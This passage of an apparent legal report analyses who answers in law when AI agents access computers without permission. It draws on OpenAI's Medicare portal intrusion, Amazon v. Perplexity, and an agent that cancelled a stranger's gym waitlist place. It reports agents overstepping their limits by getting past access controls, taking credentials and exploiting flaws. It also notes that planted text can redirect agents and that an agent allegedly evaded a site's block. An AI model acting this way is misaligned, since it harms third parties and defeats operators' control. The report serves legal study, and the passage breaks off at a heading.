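Australia also has unusually broad rules on when a company has a guilty mind. According to *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence* in the Attorney-General's Department's guide, a company has the required intention or knowledge if it expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence. Prosecutors can prove this through the board, a senior manager or the company's culture. According to Global Compliance News, they can rely on either a culture that encouraged or tolerated breaches of the law, or the company's failure to maintain one that required compliance.

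This rule is probably the best way to prosecute a laboratory, because it does not require finding an employee who wanted the break-in. If engineers repeatedly reported agents getting past access controls and managers kept rewarding the results, a court might find that the company tolerated unlawful access, though a single accident would not show that. However, the rule covers *permitting* an offence, and it is unclear how it applies when no human committed one.

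The other systems offer less. American law makes companies responsible for crimes that employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit, but an AI agent is not an employee. Germany does not convict companies of crimes. It can impose regulatory fines on them, including for poor supervision, but these fines usually still require underlying wrongdoing by a person.

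Earlier incidents could change the analysis by changing what people know. Alston & Bird discusses an agent that does something nobody anticipated, and assumes that no similar incident came before. The firm says ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or excessive permissions could affect the result. It also raises wilful blindness, the American doctrine under which people who deliberately avoid confirming a fact can count as knowing it. The doctrine helps to prove knowledge, but the main access offence requires *intentional* access, and Congress deliberately replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986.

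According to *5.2 Intention* in the guide, a person in Australia intends a result if they mean to bring it about or are "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". A laboratory that performs billions of runs might know that a few will end in a break-in, but not which ones. A prosecutor could argue that this meets the test, since the laboratory is practically certain that some break-ins will occur. The defence would answer that the charge concerns one particular access, which was extremely unlikely when the run began. The defence probably has the better argument on the present wording, especially as the defendant must also know that the access in question is unauthorised. But that argument becomes weaker the more often a particular set-up leads to break-ins.

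According to the public record, OpenAI had no such knowledge in June 2026, before it reviewed its old runs. A laboratory that repeated the June set-up today would be in a much worse legal position.

### Continuing after discovery

If staff had found the agent inside the Medicare portal and let it keep looking, all four offences could have applied to them from that moment. They would have known where it was and that it had no permission, while supplying the computing power for each further step. All four offences could also have applied to anybody who used the credentials it took.

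None of the four offences covers OpenAI's delay in telling Australia, because the access appears to have ended by August. Even keeping the stolen credentials would be an offence under section 478.3 of the Australian Code only if somebody intended to use them for a computer crime.

### Proposals to change the offences

US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators" (Mills, 2026, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*). As of mid-October prosecutors had charged no one over OpenAI's incidents, though California's attorney general had opened an inquiry.

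Australia could make a smaller change. Under the Criminal Code's general rules, recklessness applies to the result of a person's conduct unless the offence names a mental element, as section 478.1 does. Parliament could remove that section's requirements of intent and knowledge, or add a separate offence of recklessly causing unauthorised access through an automated system. The second seems better because the first would also affect people who use no automation but misunderstand what they are allowed to open.

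Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, goes further and proposes strict liability offences for developers where AI causes public harm or systemic risks. Under strict liability, the prosecution need not prove a guilty mind. This would close the gap completely, but it would also punish a company that had taken every sensible precaution. For an intrusion as minor as the Medicare one, this seems excessive, particularly when civil law can already make a careless company pay damages.

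### Suing for damages

A civil negligence claim does not require intent. The victim must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of loss that the law compensates. HSF Kramer expects negligence to raise fewer conceptual difficulties than the criminal offences. The court can examine how the company designed the test, which safeguards it had and whether anyone was watching.

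California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). The victim still has to prove the rest of the claim.

The hardest part of a negligence claim may be the loss. An agent that reads files usually damages nothing, so the victim's costs are for investigating, fixing the flaw and changing passwords. Courts in common-law countries often restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss like this. A hospital whose patients were harmed would have a far stronger case than Services Australia. A defendant could also argue that the victim had left an obvious flaw unfixed and should bear part of the cost.

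The CFAA allows victims to sue, and investigation costs count as loss if they reach $5,000 within a year. Cohen and her colleagues suggest that a victim could rely on recklessness or foreseeability. But only someone harmed by a violation of the statute can sue, so the victim would still have to prove intentional access, though to a lower standard of proof than in a prosecution.

A company might also be held responsible for its agent through vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer didn't know about them. HSF Kramer notes that no court has yet decided whether the same applies to an AI agent. An agent is like an employee in that the company chooses its tasks and benefits from its work. But vicarious liability normally requires the employee to have committed a wrong, and software cannot commit one.

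Lawyers disagree about how much the civil law needs to change. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, favours targeted refinements to existing law, and Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as a way to govern the development of the most general AI models. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, wants larger changes so that AI companies are held responsible for their systems' conduct. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the central choice as one between strict liability and liability only for failing to take reasonable precautions.

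Jack Nelson, a software company's lawyer, suggested to the Associated Press a comparison with a tiger whose owner had not locked the cage, though he was unsure it quite fit. The comparison is an argument for negligence, because it depends on the owner's failure to lock the cage. The common law is stricter and traditionally makes a tiger's owner pay for the harm even if the cage was securely locked. This rule, called strict liability, makes sense for agents if victims cannot realistically find out what went wrong inside a laboratory. Negligence would work much better if laboratories had to keep and disclose good records.

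Product law is of limited use here. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove that a defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. However, only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, so it would not compensate a company or the operator of a government portal. OpenAI also never placed the model in the Medicare case on the market.

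In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) sees essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers. When a customer builds an agent on a developer's model, the developer can blame the customer's instructions and the customer can blame the model. Axios adds a harder example, in which a business runs an openly published model on a cloud service and the victim might not know which company to pursue.

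### Which court, and whose law?

Suppose a German company runs an agent on a Californian developer's model, and the agent disables an Australian clinic's booking system. The clinic could generally sue both the company and the developer in Australia, because it suffered the damage there. An Australian court applies the law of the place where the wrong occurred, which would probably be Australia.

The clinic could instead sue the developer in California, where the developer is based. A Californian court would compare the interests of the places involved to decide which law to apply, and might decline to hear the case if Australia were a much more convenient place for a trial. The clinic could also sue the operator in Germany, where the operator is based. Under the EU's Rome II regulation, the law of the country where the damage occurred normally applies, so a German judge might have to decide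 the case under Australian law.

If the clinic wins in Australia, it still has to collect the money. Australia has no general treaty with the United States on enforcing judgments, but most American states, including California, have statutes for recognising foreign awards of money. These statutes exclude fines and other penalties, so an Australian regulator could not use them to collect a fine. The developer could oppose recognition by arguing that the Australian court had no proper jurisdiction over it. A company with assets in Australia is more exposed, because the court can reach those assets directly.

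### Extradition

Extradition applies only to people, so Australia could ask the United States to surrender an OpenAI engineer or manager, but not the company itself. Australia could prosecute the company without having anybody in custody, though a company that stayed away and had no assets in Australia might ignore the result.

The extradition treaty between Australia and the United States covers conduct that both countries punish with a maximum of more than one year in prison. Australia's section 478.1 carries a maximum of two years, but the basic American offence carries exactly one, so Australia would have to show an aggravated form, such as acting for commercial advantage or obtaining information worth more than $5,000. The agent in the Medicare case was looking for a public statistic, so a value above $5,000 would be hard to prove. Commercial advantage is more plausible for a company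 training a product, although OpenAI did not plan to release this model.

Intent would be another obstacle to an extradition request. An American judge has to find enough evidence to justify a trial, and the Secretary of State then makes the final decision. On the facts OpenAI has disclosed, no named employee appears to have had the mental state the offence requires in either country. If Australia did issue a warrant, it might mainly limit where the person named in it could safely travel.

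American prosecutors could bring their own case. The executive order of 2 June 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritise CFAA enforcement against people who use AI to break into computers, but it does not change what prosecutors must prove. Cohen and her colleagues quote the order's reference to "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data".

### The two cybercrime treaties

The Budapest Convention is the main treaty on computer crime. The Council of Europe opened it for signature in 2001, and it took effect in 2004. About 80 countries belong to it, including Australia, Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States, but not China or Russia.

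The convention's members must make intentional access to a computer without right a crime, which helps explain why their laws look alike. They must also make companies liable for offences that a senior person commits for the company's benefit, or that poor supervision makes possible. But even the supervision rule refers to a "natural person" acting under the company's authority, so it doesn't clearly cover an unsupervised AI agent. The convention can serve as a basis for extradition, and its members must help each other preserve and obtain electronic evidence.

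The UN Cybercrime Convention could eventually cover more of the world. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and more than 60 states, including Australia, Britain, China and Russia, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States did not sign there. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. It had only a few ratifications in early 2026, so it is very unlikely to be in force yet.

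Its definition of illegal access also requires intent, so it would not cover an intrusion that nobody planned. It would be useful for helping countries that have no other treaty cooperate, for instance if an agent run from China entered a system in Australia. Human rights groups object that governments could use the same cooperation to pursue critics, since it extends to evidence of many serious offences unrelated to hacking.

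### Getting evidence from an American laboratory

A foreign prosecutor would want the task the staff gave the agent, the log of its actions, the network settings, and employees' messages about the risk. The task and the log might show how the agent got in, but the messages are more likely to show what anyone intended or knew.

The quickest way to get a laboratory's records of its own tests is to ask for them. A laboratory may generally hand them over voluntarily, as OpenAI offered to do in its September email to Services Australia. But the laboratory chooses what to include, and one that expected charges would probably disclose less.

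A prosecutor who expects resistance should first ask for the records to be preserved. This is important in cases involving agents because some AI laboratories delete records on a schedule. Each member of the Budapest Convention has a contact point available at all hours, and data preserved under the convention must be kept for at least 60 days to allow time for a formal request.

Australia would make a formal request through mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to gather evidence. Its Attorney-General's Department would send the request to the US Justice Department, whose lawyers can ask a federal court for a search warrant, a subpoena or an order to testify. The laboratory can object, for example because a document contains confidential legal advice. Employees can refuse to incriminate themselves, but the company cannot. The US government may decline a request that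 would harm its security or other essential interests, which could matter for a laboratory that does classified work. The process often takes many months.

Under an agreement in force since January 2024, Australian authorities can seek electronic data faster by sending orders directly to American service providers, but this mostly would not help. The agreement covers only offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years, which excludes section 478.1 but includes section 477.2. The orders also may not target Americans or American companies. Australia could therefore use them to identify a non-American customer who had sent an agent into an Australian bank, but not to investigate the laboratory.

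## Can an agent lawfully browse, log in or scan abroad for a user?

An agent may usually read public web pages in another country for its user. Ignoring a notice that bars bots is rarely a crime when the agent only reads a page, but it can break a contract or, in the EU, infringe copyright. The law is less settled on whether users can have an agent log in to their own accounts when the site forbids it. In August 2026, an American appeals court ruled for an agent's developer on narrow grounds. Scanning for security flaws is the riskiest of the three, because some countries punish tests that others tolerate.

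In these everyday cases, unlike the Medicare intrusion, the user normally wants the agent to do what it does. Intent is therefore easier to prove, and most of the argument is about permission.

### Public pages

The leading American case is *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ, a data company, copied public profiles from LinkedIn, and LinkedIn demanded that it stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the CFAA probably does not prohibit access to pages that anyone can open without a password, even after such a demand.

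The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems leads to the same result, because it requires member states to punish intentional access only if the person infringes a security measure, and an open timetable has none. Japan's Unauthorised Computer Access Act applies only to computers with an access control. An agent that reads the Osaka ferry timetable for a user in Lisbon therefore commits no hacking offence under any of these rules.

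Sending many requests to a site can still lead to arrest. In 2010, Japanese police arrested a man whose program was collecting details of new books from a public library's online catalogue in Okazaki, at about one request per second. The catalogue kept crashing, and the police suspected him of obstructing the library's business. The crashes turned out to result from a fault in the library's software. Prosecutors decided not to indict him, but he had already spent about three weeks in custody. A badly written agent can easily send requests faster than his program did.

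Other laws apply to what the agent copies. Copyright does not protect bare facts such as sailing times, and Japan's Copyright Act allows copying for data analysis unless it unreasonably harms the copyright owner. The EU has a separate right for databases. A company that invested substantially in collecting its data can object if someone extracts a substantial part of it, or repeatedly and systematically extracts small parts. Only database makers based in the EU have this right, so it covers a ferry company in Piraeus but not the one in Osaka. One question about Friday's ferry would not infringe the right, but an operator might infringe it if its agents checked every sailing every day.

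Data protection law covers personal data even on pages that anyone can read. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to foreign companies that monitor people's behaviour in the EU. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI, an American company, €30.5 million for building a face-recognition database from photographs on public websites. The GDPR exempts people who handle data for purely personal purposes, such as looking up an old friend, but not the company that provides the agent.

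### Sites that refuse bots

Many sites use a text file called robots.txt to list which bots should avoid which pages. The software engineer Martijn Koster proposed the format in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, published a formal specification in 2022. A site's server will normally still send a page to a bot that ignores the file. The specification describes the rules as "not a form of access authorization".

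In December 2025 a federal judge in New York rejected a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had unlawfully circumvented its robots.txt files. The judge compared such a file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass.

Developers also dispute whether robots.txt applies to personal agents, since the specification is about crawlers, which visit many pages automatically. OpenAI tells site owners in its documentation that the rules may not apply to visits a user has started. That is reasonable when an agent opens one page in place of the user's browser, but less convincing when one request sends the agent through two hundred pages.

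A robots.txt file has more legal weight in the EU. The 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access copy works for text and data mining, unless the owner has reserved that right. For online material, the owner must make the reservation machine-readable, and can use robots.txt to do so. An agent that ignores the file may therefore infringe copyright, although fetching one page to answer a question may not count as mining.

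Terms of service can bind a visitor who has agreed to them. hiQ succeeded against LinkedIn on hacking law but later lost over the user agreement and accepted a $500,000 judgment. American courts generally don't enforce terms that a site only links to at the bottom of a page, unless the visitor knew about them. But an agent that clicks "I agree" probably binds its user, because nearly every American state has adopted a uniform law under which a program can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did.

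European courts also enforce such terms, within limits. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that a site may restrict the use of its data by contract even if neither copyright nor the database right protects the data. But in 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a travel portal did not compete unfairly merely by booking flights for customers on an airline's site against the site's terms. The court indicated that overcoming a technical barrier could change the result. According to the preamble to the 2013 directive, breaking terms of service should not be the sole basis for a prosecution.

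### Amazon v. Perplexity

Logging in is legally harder because the user has the password but the company owns the server. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the court sided with Facebook. With users' permission, Power's website collected their contacts from several social networks. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Facebook could revoke Power's access even though users had shared their logins voluntarily. Power violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter.

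Amazon relied on this precedent against Perplexity. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon from inside a customer's account. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to use only the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026). Amazon alleged that Comet broke both rules.

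Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. The complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around it. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed how the Assistant identified itself. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of intentionally evading identification and of apparently putting customers' data at risk.

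Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's similar statute. Contract law was less obviously useful because Amazon's conditions apply to customers who use an agent, not to companies like Perplexity, as IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out. Amazon had at first suspended some customers' accounts but then reversed course.

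On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The order apparently never took effect, because she delayed it for a week and the Ninth Circuit then suspended it during the appeal.

The Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) decided the case on who "accessed" Amazon's computers and did not decide whose permission counts. Access means entering a computer system. Comet runs on the customer's own machine, where the Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the site but, on the evidence before the court, never contact Amazon's servers directly. The court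 concluded that the customer accesses Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool. The Assistant could not itself violate the statute, which applies only to people and companies.

The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve real ambiguities in the defendant's favour. Smith also worried that if Perplexity was gaining unauthorised access, its customers could be guilty of helping it do so. Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. For example, Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price.

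The ruling is narrow and does not overrule *Power Ventures*, where the judges assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook. Applying the ruling to every agent would also be risky. OpenAI's cloud browser contacts sites from a computer separate from the user's, which is closer to what Power did. The same shopping errand could therefore be lawful or unlawful in the United States depending on where the browser runs. That is a poor basis for a lasting rule, since the customer may see no difference.

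Other American courts may define access more broadly. In *Ryanair v. Booking Holdings*, Booking argued that it had not itself accessed Ryanair's site, but a federal court in Delaware let the case proceed. A jury found in 2024 that Booking had violated the CFAA, though the judge later overturned the verdict because Ryanair had not proved the required $5,000 loss.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its Perplexity ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon filed an amended complaint eleven days later. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. It also relies on contract law, and Smith had noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms for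 users. The dispute remains unresolved, and Amazon might also revive the hacking claims if it can show that Perplexity's servers did more than the judges believed, because the court left open what it would decide on different facts.

Amazon has also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Customers who used Muse to shop there in September saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

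### Is the user's consent enough elsewhere?

Japan's statute forbids entering another person's password over a network unless that person has agreed. The user in Lisbon can therefore let an agent change a ferry booking without either the user or the operator committing this offence, even if the ferry company forbids agents. The user's agreement does not cover exploiting a flaw, which requires permission from whoever administers the system.

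British law is less favourable. Under the Computer Misuse Act, a person needs to be entitled to control access or have the consent of someone who is. Customers arguably control access to their own accounts, but a court could decide that only the company does. The EU directive recognises permission from the system's owner or "another right holder", so the customer's consent might be enough.

The EU has a more specific rule for payment accounts. With the customer's consent, licensed services may access the customer's account data, but they must identify themselves to the bank each time. The bank cannot require them to sign a contract. A similar rule for shopping agents would address Amazon's complaint about disguised agents, but would not give Amazon the control it wants over which agents may use its store.

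### The gym booking

Consent to log in does not cover everything an agent might do once logged in. On 10 August 2026, Cam Wilson and Rhiannon Hobbins of Australia's ABC News reported that a man named Andrew had asked an agent to book his gym classes. He used OpenClaw, free software that lets an AI model act through other programs, reportedly with Anthropic's Claude as the model.

The agent found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on a waiting list, and the agent moved him up to third by cancelling the place of the person at the top. He told it to undo this, but it could not. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the gym's software did not check who was cancelling a place, but it did check who was making a booking or joining a list, so the agent could not put the person back. Andrew then had the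 agent report the flaw to the software's supplier.

Accounts differ on whether the agent cancelled the stranger's place before or after Andrew asked to move up. According to The Next Web, ABC reported that the cancellation came first. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* puts the request first. Some members of the public doubted the whole story because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products. But the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) treated the report as a useful warning and recommended that people review and approve what their agents do.

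A request to jump the queue could suggest that Andrew accepted improper methods. Florian Roth, a security researcher, argued that the gym offered no legitimate way to do what Andrew asked. Even so, the basic Australian access offence requires Andrew to have known that the agent would remove someone else, and asking whether it could move him up the list is weak evidence of that. If he had learned what happened and then told the agent to remove the next two people, his defence would have been much weaker.

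A prosecution under that offence faces a second obstacle, because the offence covers only data behind an access control. Andrew's login was an access control, but the software had no control on cancelling other people's places, so a defendant could argue that the offence did not cover those cancellations.

Hayden Delaney, a lawyer at Thomsons, told ABC that liability might fall on the user, the designer of the agent software, the model's developer or even the operator of the vulnerable system. The stranger lost only a place in a queue, so a lawsuit would hardly be worth bringing, and the gym could more easily close Andrew's account.

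### What a scan does

Andrew's agent discovered the missing check by trying it on a real customer, but many scans are much less intrusive. A computer offers its services through numbered ports, such as port 443 for secure web pages. A port scanner sends each port a connection request. The computer accepts if a program is listening, refuses if none is, or sends nothing if a firewall drops the request. Programs that accept often reveal their name and version, which the scanner can compare with lists of known flaws.

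A port scan alone opens no protected file, but testing for a flaw can itself be unauthorised access. Such a test sends input that the program may mishandle. For example, an agent might change the booking number in a web address to see whether a ferry company's server returns another passenger's details. If it does, the agent has already obtained a stranger's data.

Courts in different countries have disagreed even about port scans. In *Moulton v. VC3* (2000), an American court found that a contractor's scan did not violate the CFAA because it had not damaged the target. In 2003, Finland's Supreme Court ruled that a teenager who had scanned a bank's network had attempted to break in. In 2004, an Israeli judge acquitted a man who had scanned the website of Mossad, the country's foreign intelligence service, and suggested that people who check sites for weaknesses can serve the public good.

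The scanner's purpose explains much of the difference. A user who asks an agent whether a shop's website is safe has a better defence than one who wants a way around a booking limit. But a good motive may not help once the agent tests a site for flaws. In 2005 a British court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant who had donated on a tsunami appeal's website and then feared it was fake. He had altered the web address to check whether the site exposed files it should not, and did no damage.

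Japan passed a law in 2018 to let a government research institute try common passwords on the country's internet-connected devices. Without the law, the institute's staff could have committed unauthorised access by trying them.

### Safe harbours for security research

The safest basis for a scan is the owner's permission. Many companies publish policies that invite researchers to test named systems, although some of these policies exclude automated scanners.

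Legal protection for security research done without permission depends on the country. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. To qualify, researchers must aim solely to find or fix flaws, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve security. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing.

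A Belgian statute protects researchers who do not intend harm or fraud and do only what is necessary to confirm a flaw. They must send a first notice to the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. Portugal's exemption, adopted in December 2025, also requires prompt reporting and excludes methods such as stealing passwords or deliberately altering data.

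These protections apply only in the country that grants them. The user in Lisbon might be safe from Portuguese prosecutors but not from Japanese ones if the agent tested a server in Osaka. An agent that probes a ferry site for a cheaper fare would not qualify anyway, because the user isn't trying to improve security. Andrew would not qualify either, even though he later reported the gym flaw, because the agent had already used it for his benefit.

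### When the user is a police force

Police need a further legal basis, because investigating in another state normally requires that state's consent. Article 32 of the Budapest Convention makes two exceptions. Police in a member state may access publicly available data wherever it is stored. They may also obtain data stored in another member state with the lawful and voluntary consent of someone who has authority to disclose it.

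For example, Portuguese police could run an agent that reads public posts on a Japanese forum. If a witness in Lisbon agreed, the agent could also download the witness's messages from a server in Japan. Under a 2014 guidance note from the committee of the convention's members, Article 32 applies only to specific criminal investigations, so it would not justify a general search of private accounts. The committee also doubted that service providers could normally give valid consent to disclosing their users' data, but it did allow police to register for services open to the public.

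Russia objects to the consent exception as an infringement of sovereignty. The background to this objection is a case from 2000, in which the FBI lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a fake job interview, recorded the passwords they typed and used them to copy files from computers in Russia. An American judge admitted the evidence, and Russian authorities charged an FBI agent with hacking.

The dispute is sharper when police don't know where a computer is. In 2015 the FBI used a single warrant to send tracking software to visitors to a child-abuse site, reaching more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries. Since 2016, American rules have expressly let judges issue warrants for computers whose users have hidden their location, and Dutch law also allows some such searches. Supporters argue that police cannot ask permission from a state they cannot identify. That is a good reason to allow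 an initial search, but a weak reason to let police continue once they learn the location.

The EU's Court of Justice held in 2024 that a member state must notify another when it intercepts communications from devices in that state, which gives the other state a chance to object. In that case, French police had collected messages from EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals, including messages from phones in Germany.

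An AI agent used by police can move from a permitted search to a disputed one in a single run. For example, it might read public posts, find a password in one and use it to log in to a private account. Article 32 would cover reading the posts but not the login, because the account's owner never agreed to it.

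## What can the target state do in response?

A state that finds a foreign agent in its network can always block the agent, protest, and restrict the developer's business on its own territory. Disabling the developer's servers abroad is much harder to justify. It may be justified only if the developer's home state has breached international law, or if the target state faces an emergency it cannot resolve any other way. After the Medicare intrusion, Australia relied on domestic measures and, as far as the public record shows, never accused the United States of breaking international law.

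| Response | What the target state must show | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the agent on its own network | Nothing | The service may go down for everyone |
| Protest, sanctions on people or companies, limits on market access | No breach by another state | Its own laws and its trade treaties |
| Countermeasures | A breach attributable to the state they are aimed at | Proportionate, reversible and without force |
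| Plea of necessity | Grave and imminent peril to an essential interest | No other way out |
| Force in self-defence | An armed attack | Necessary and proportionate |

Suppose an agent has got into the system that pays Medicare benefits and is changing records. The agent's traffic comes from a data centre in Virginia, where it is Saturday night, and nobody at the developer answers the phone.

Australian officials would start with their own network. They can cut the connection, cancel passwords and restore the records from backups, and no other state has a right to object. They could also plant text telling the agent to stop, since language models sometimes follow instructions they come across in a task. Planting the text would raise a question of international law only if it led the agent to do damage in Virginia.

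### Protest, sanctions and market access

A retorsion is an unfriendly but lawful act, such as issuing a public rebuke, expelling a diplomat or ending voluntary cooperation. Stroppa notes in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* that retorsion is always available to an injured state, whereas the other remedies depend on specific circumstances.

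A message to the US government would be the most useful retorsion while the agent is active, because the US may be able to reach the developer when Australia can't. The message would also give the US notice, which matters if Australia later claims that the US failed to exercise due diligence.

A state can sanction people without accusing their government of anything. In 2022 criminals stole the records of millions of customers of Medibank, an Australian health insurer. The Australian Federal Police's *AFP opening statement* describes how investigators traced the theft to Russia, identified an alleged offender and prepared a statement of the case against him. In January 2024 Australia imposed financial sanctions and a travel ban on the man, Aleksandr Ermakov.

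Similar sanctions on an AI company would be drastic. Financial sanctions typically make it a crime to give the target money, so Australians could no longer pay for the company's products. That might be justified if the developer refused to stop its agents, but hardly if it had reported an accident and apologised.

Australia has more practical leverage over companies that want to build there. When the Medicare news broke, OpenAI had a partner for a 612-megawatt data centre in Sydney that still needed state approval. Anthropic had a local partner for a 2.16-gigawatt one in Queensland, which needed approval from the state and the Foreign Investment Review Board. According to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), policy experts thought the breach could lead planners to give more weight to "social licence", meaning whether a company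 benefits the community, when considering such projects.

Trade treaties limit this leverage. Australia's free trade agreement with the United States entitles American companies to equal treatment in many services, with exceptions for matters such as security. Safety rules that also bind Australian developers are therefore easier to defend than a ban on one American company. None of these measures would remove the agent from the payment system that night.

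### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful, but that an injured state may take to make a responsible state comply. It does not have to involve computers. Australia could, for example, suspend a treaty duty to help American prosecutors gather evidence. Articles 49 to 54 of the Articles on State Responsibility set the conditions:

- Article 49: The injured state may act only against the state responsible for the breach, and only to make it stop or repair the damage. Punishment is not a permitted aim. The measures must be temporary and, as far as possible, allow the injured state to resume its own obligations afterwards.
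- Article 50: The state may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or interfere with the protection of diplomats and embassies.
- Article 51: The measures must be proportionate to the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights involved.
- Article 52: The injured state must first call on the other state to comply. It must also announce its decision and offer to negotiate, but it may skip this second step for urgent measures needed to preserve its rights. It must hold off if the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides.
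- Article 53: The measures must end once the responsible state has complied.
- Article 54: The articles leave open whether states that were not themselves injured may take countermeasures too.

A disproportionate response is unlawful even when the other state broke the law first. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), Hungary had abandoned a dam project in breach of a treaty with Czechoslovakia, which responded by diverting most of the water from the stretch of the Danube along their border. The International Court of Justice found the diversion disproportionate.

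Governments disagree about how some of these conditions apply online. Britain says it need not always give notice before responding to a covert intrusion, because a warning could expose its capabilities or let the intruder prepare. Estonia said in 2019 that states could take countermeasures on behalf of an injured ally. France rejected this view that year, and Canada has since found too little state practice to support it. It is therefore uncertain whether New Zealand could take countermeasures on Australia's behalf.

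Australia would not meet the requirements of Article 49 in the case of the payment-system agent, because the agent belongs to a private company and its acts are not normally attributable to the United States. If an American intelligence agency were running the agent, attribution would be easy, but Australia would still have to show that the agency had broken a rule of international law. That would be awkward because Australia has never said when an intrusion violates sovereignty.

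### When attribution fails

Australia could also rely on due diligence. If the United States owes Australia a duty to take reasonable steps against the agent and fails to take them, it commits its own breach. Australia could then take countermeasures without proving that any official was behind the agent. The Tallinn Manual accepts this reasoning.

In the example, Australia would send the United States the network addresses, describe the damage and ask it to stop the agent. If US officials confirm that they have read the message but do nothing for two days while the agent corrupts more records, even though they have the means to reach the developer, most governments that accept the duty would probably see a breach. If the officials try for two days to stop the agent and fail, the United States has not breached the duty, and Australia has no right to countermeasures however much damage the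 agent does.

The response should also be proportionate to the United States' failure. It would be unfair to count harm from before the warning, because due diligence would not have prevented it. Suspending cooperation on evidence until officials contacted the developer would serve the purpose of countermeasures well. Disabling the agent's servers would serve it less well, because that would stop the agent without putting much pressure on the government. Schmitt has nevertheless argued that a victim may act directly against a private group's computers in these circumstances.

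This route depends on a disputed duty. Australia would do best to rely on the United States' own statement about notified activity and keep proof of its notification. American lawyers would point out that Australia's own position uses only the word "should". If a court later found no duty or no breach, Australia's countermeasure would itself be unlawful.

### Necessity

A state can plead necessity under Article 25 even if there is no wrongdoer. The plea can excuse breaking an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state it affects or of the international community. A state cannot rely on necessity if it contributed to the emergency.

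The International Law Commission's commentary gives the example of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. After other efforts had failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and it did not have to show that Liberia had done anything wrong.

Necessity seems well suited to cases where an agent's owner is unknown or can't be reached. Germany has accepted that a state may rely on necessity even when it cannot attribute an operation. The Netherlands counts the electricity grid, the water supply and the banking system among a state's essential interests. Health benefit payments could plausibly qualify too if a long interruption would stop people getting treatment.

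The harder condition to meet is that no other lawful means is available. According to the Commission, the plea fails even if the alternative costs more or is less convenient. Australia could normally disconnect the payment system and process urgent claims by hand. The plea would be stronger if an agent had spread through hospital equipment that doctors could not switch off without endangering patients, and both the US government and the developer had failed to respond.

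Poor security might defeat the plea of necessity, because the owner could have fixed many of the flaws that agents exploit. However, the commentary requires a state's contribution to the emergency to be substantial. One missed update probably would not be enough, but ignoring repeated warnings about the same flaw might be. Even if the plea succeeds, Australia might still have to compensate anyone who suffered damage from its response.

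### Disabling the servers in Virginia

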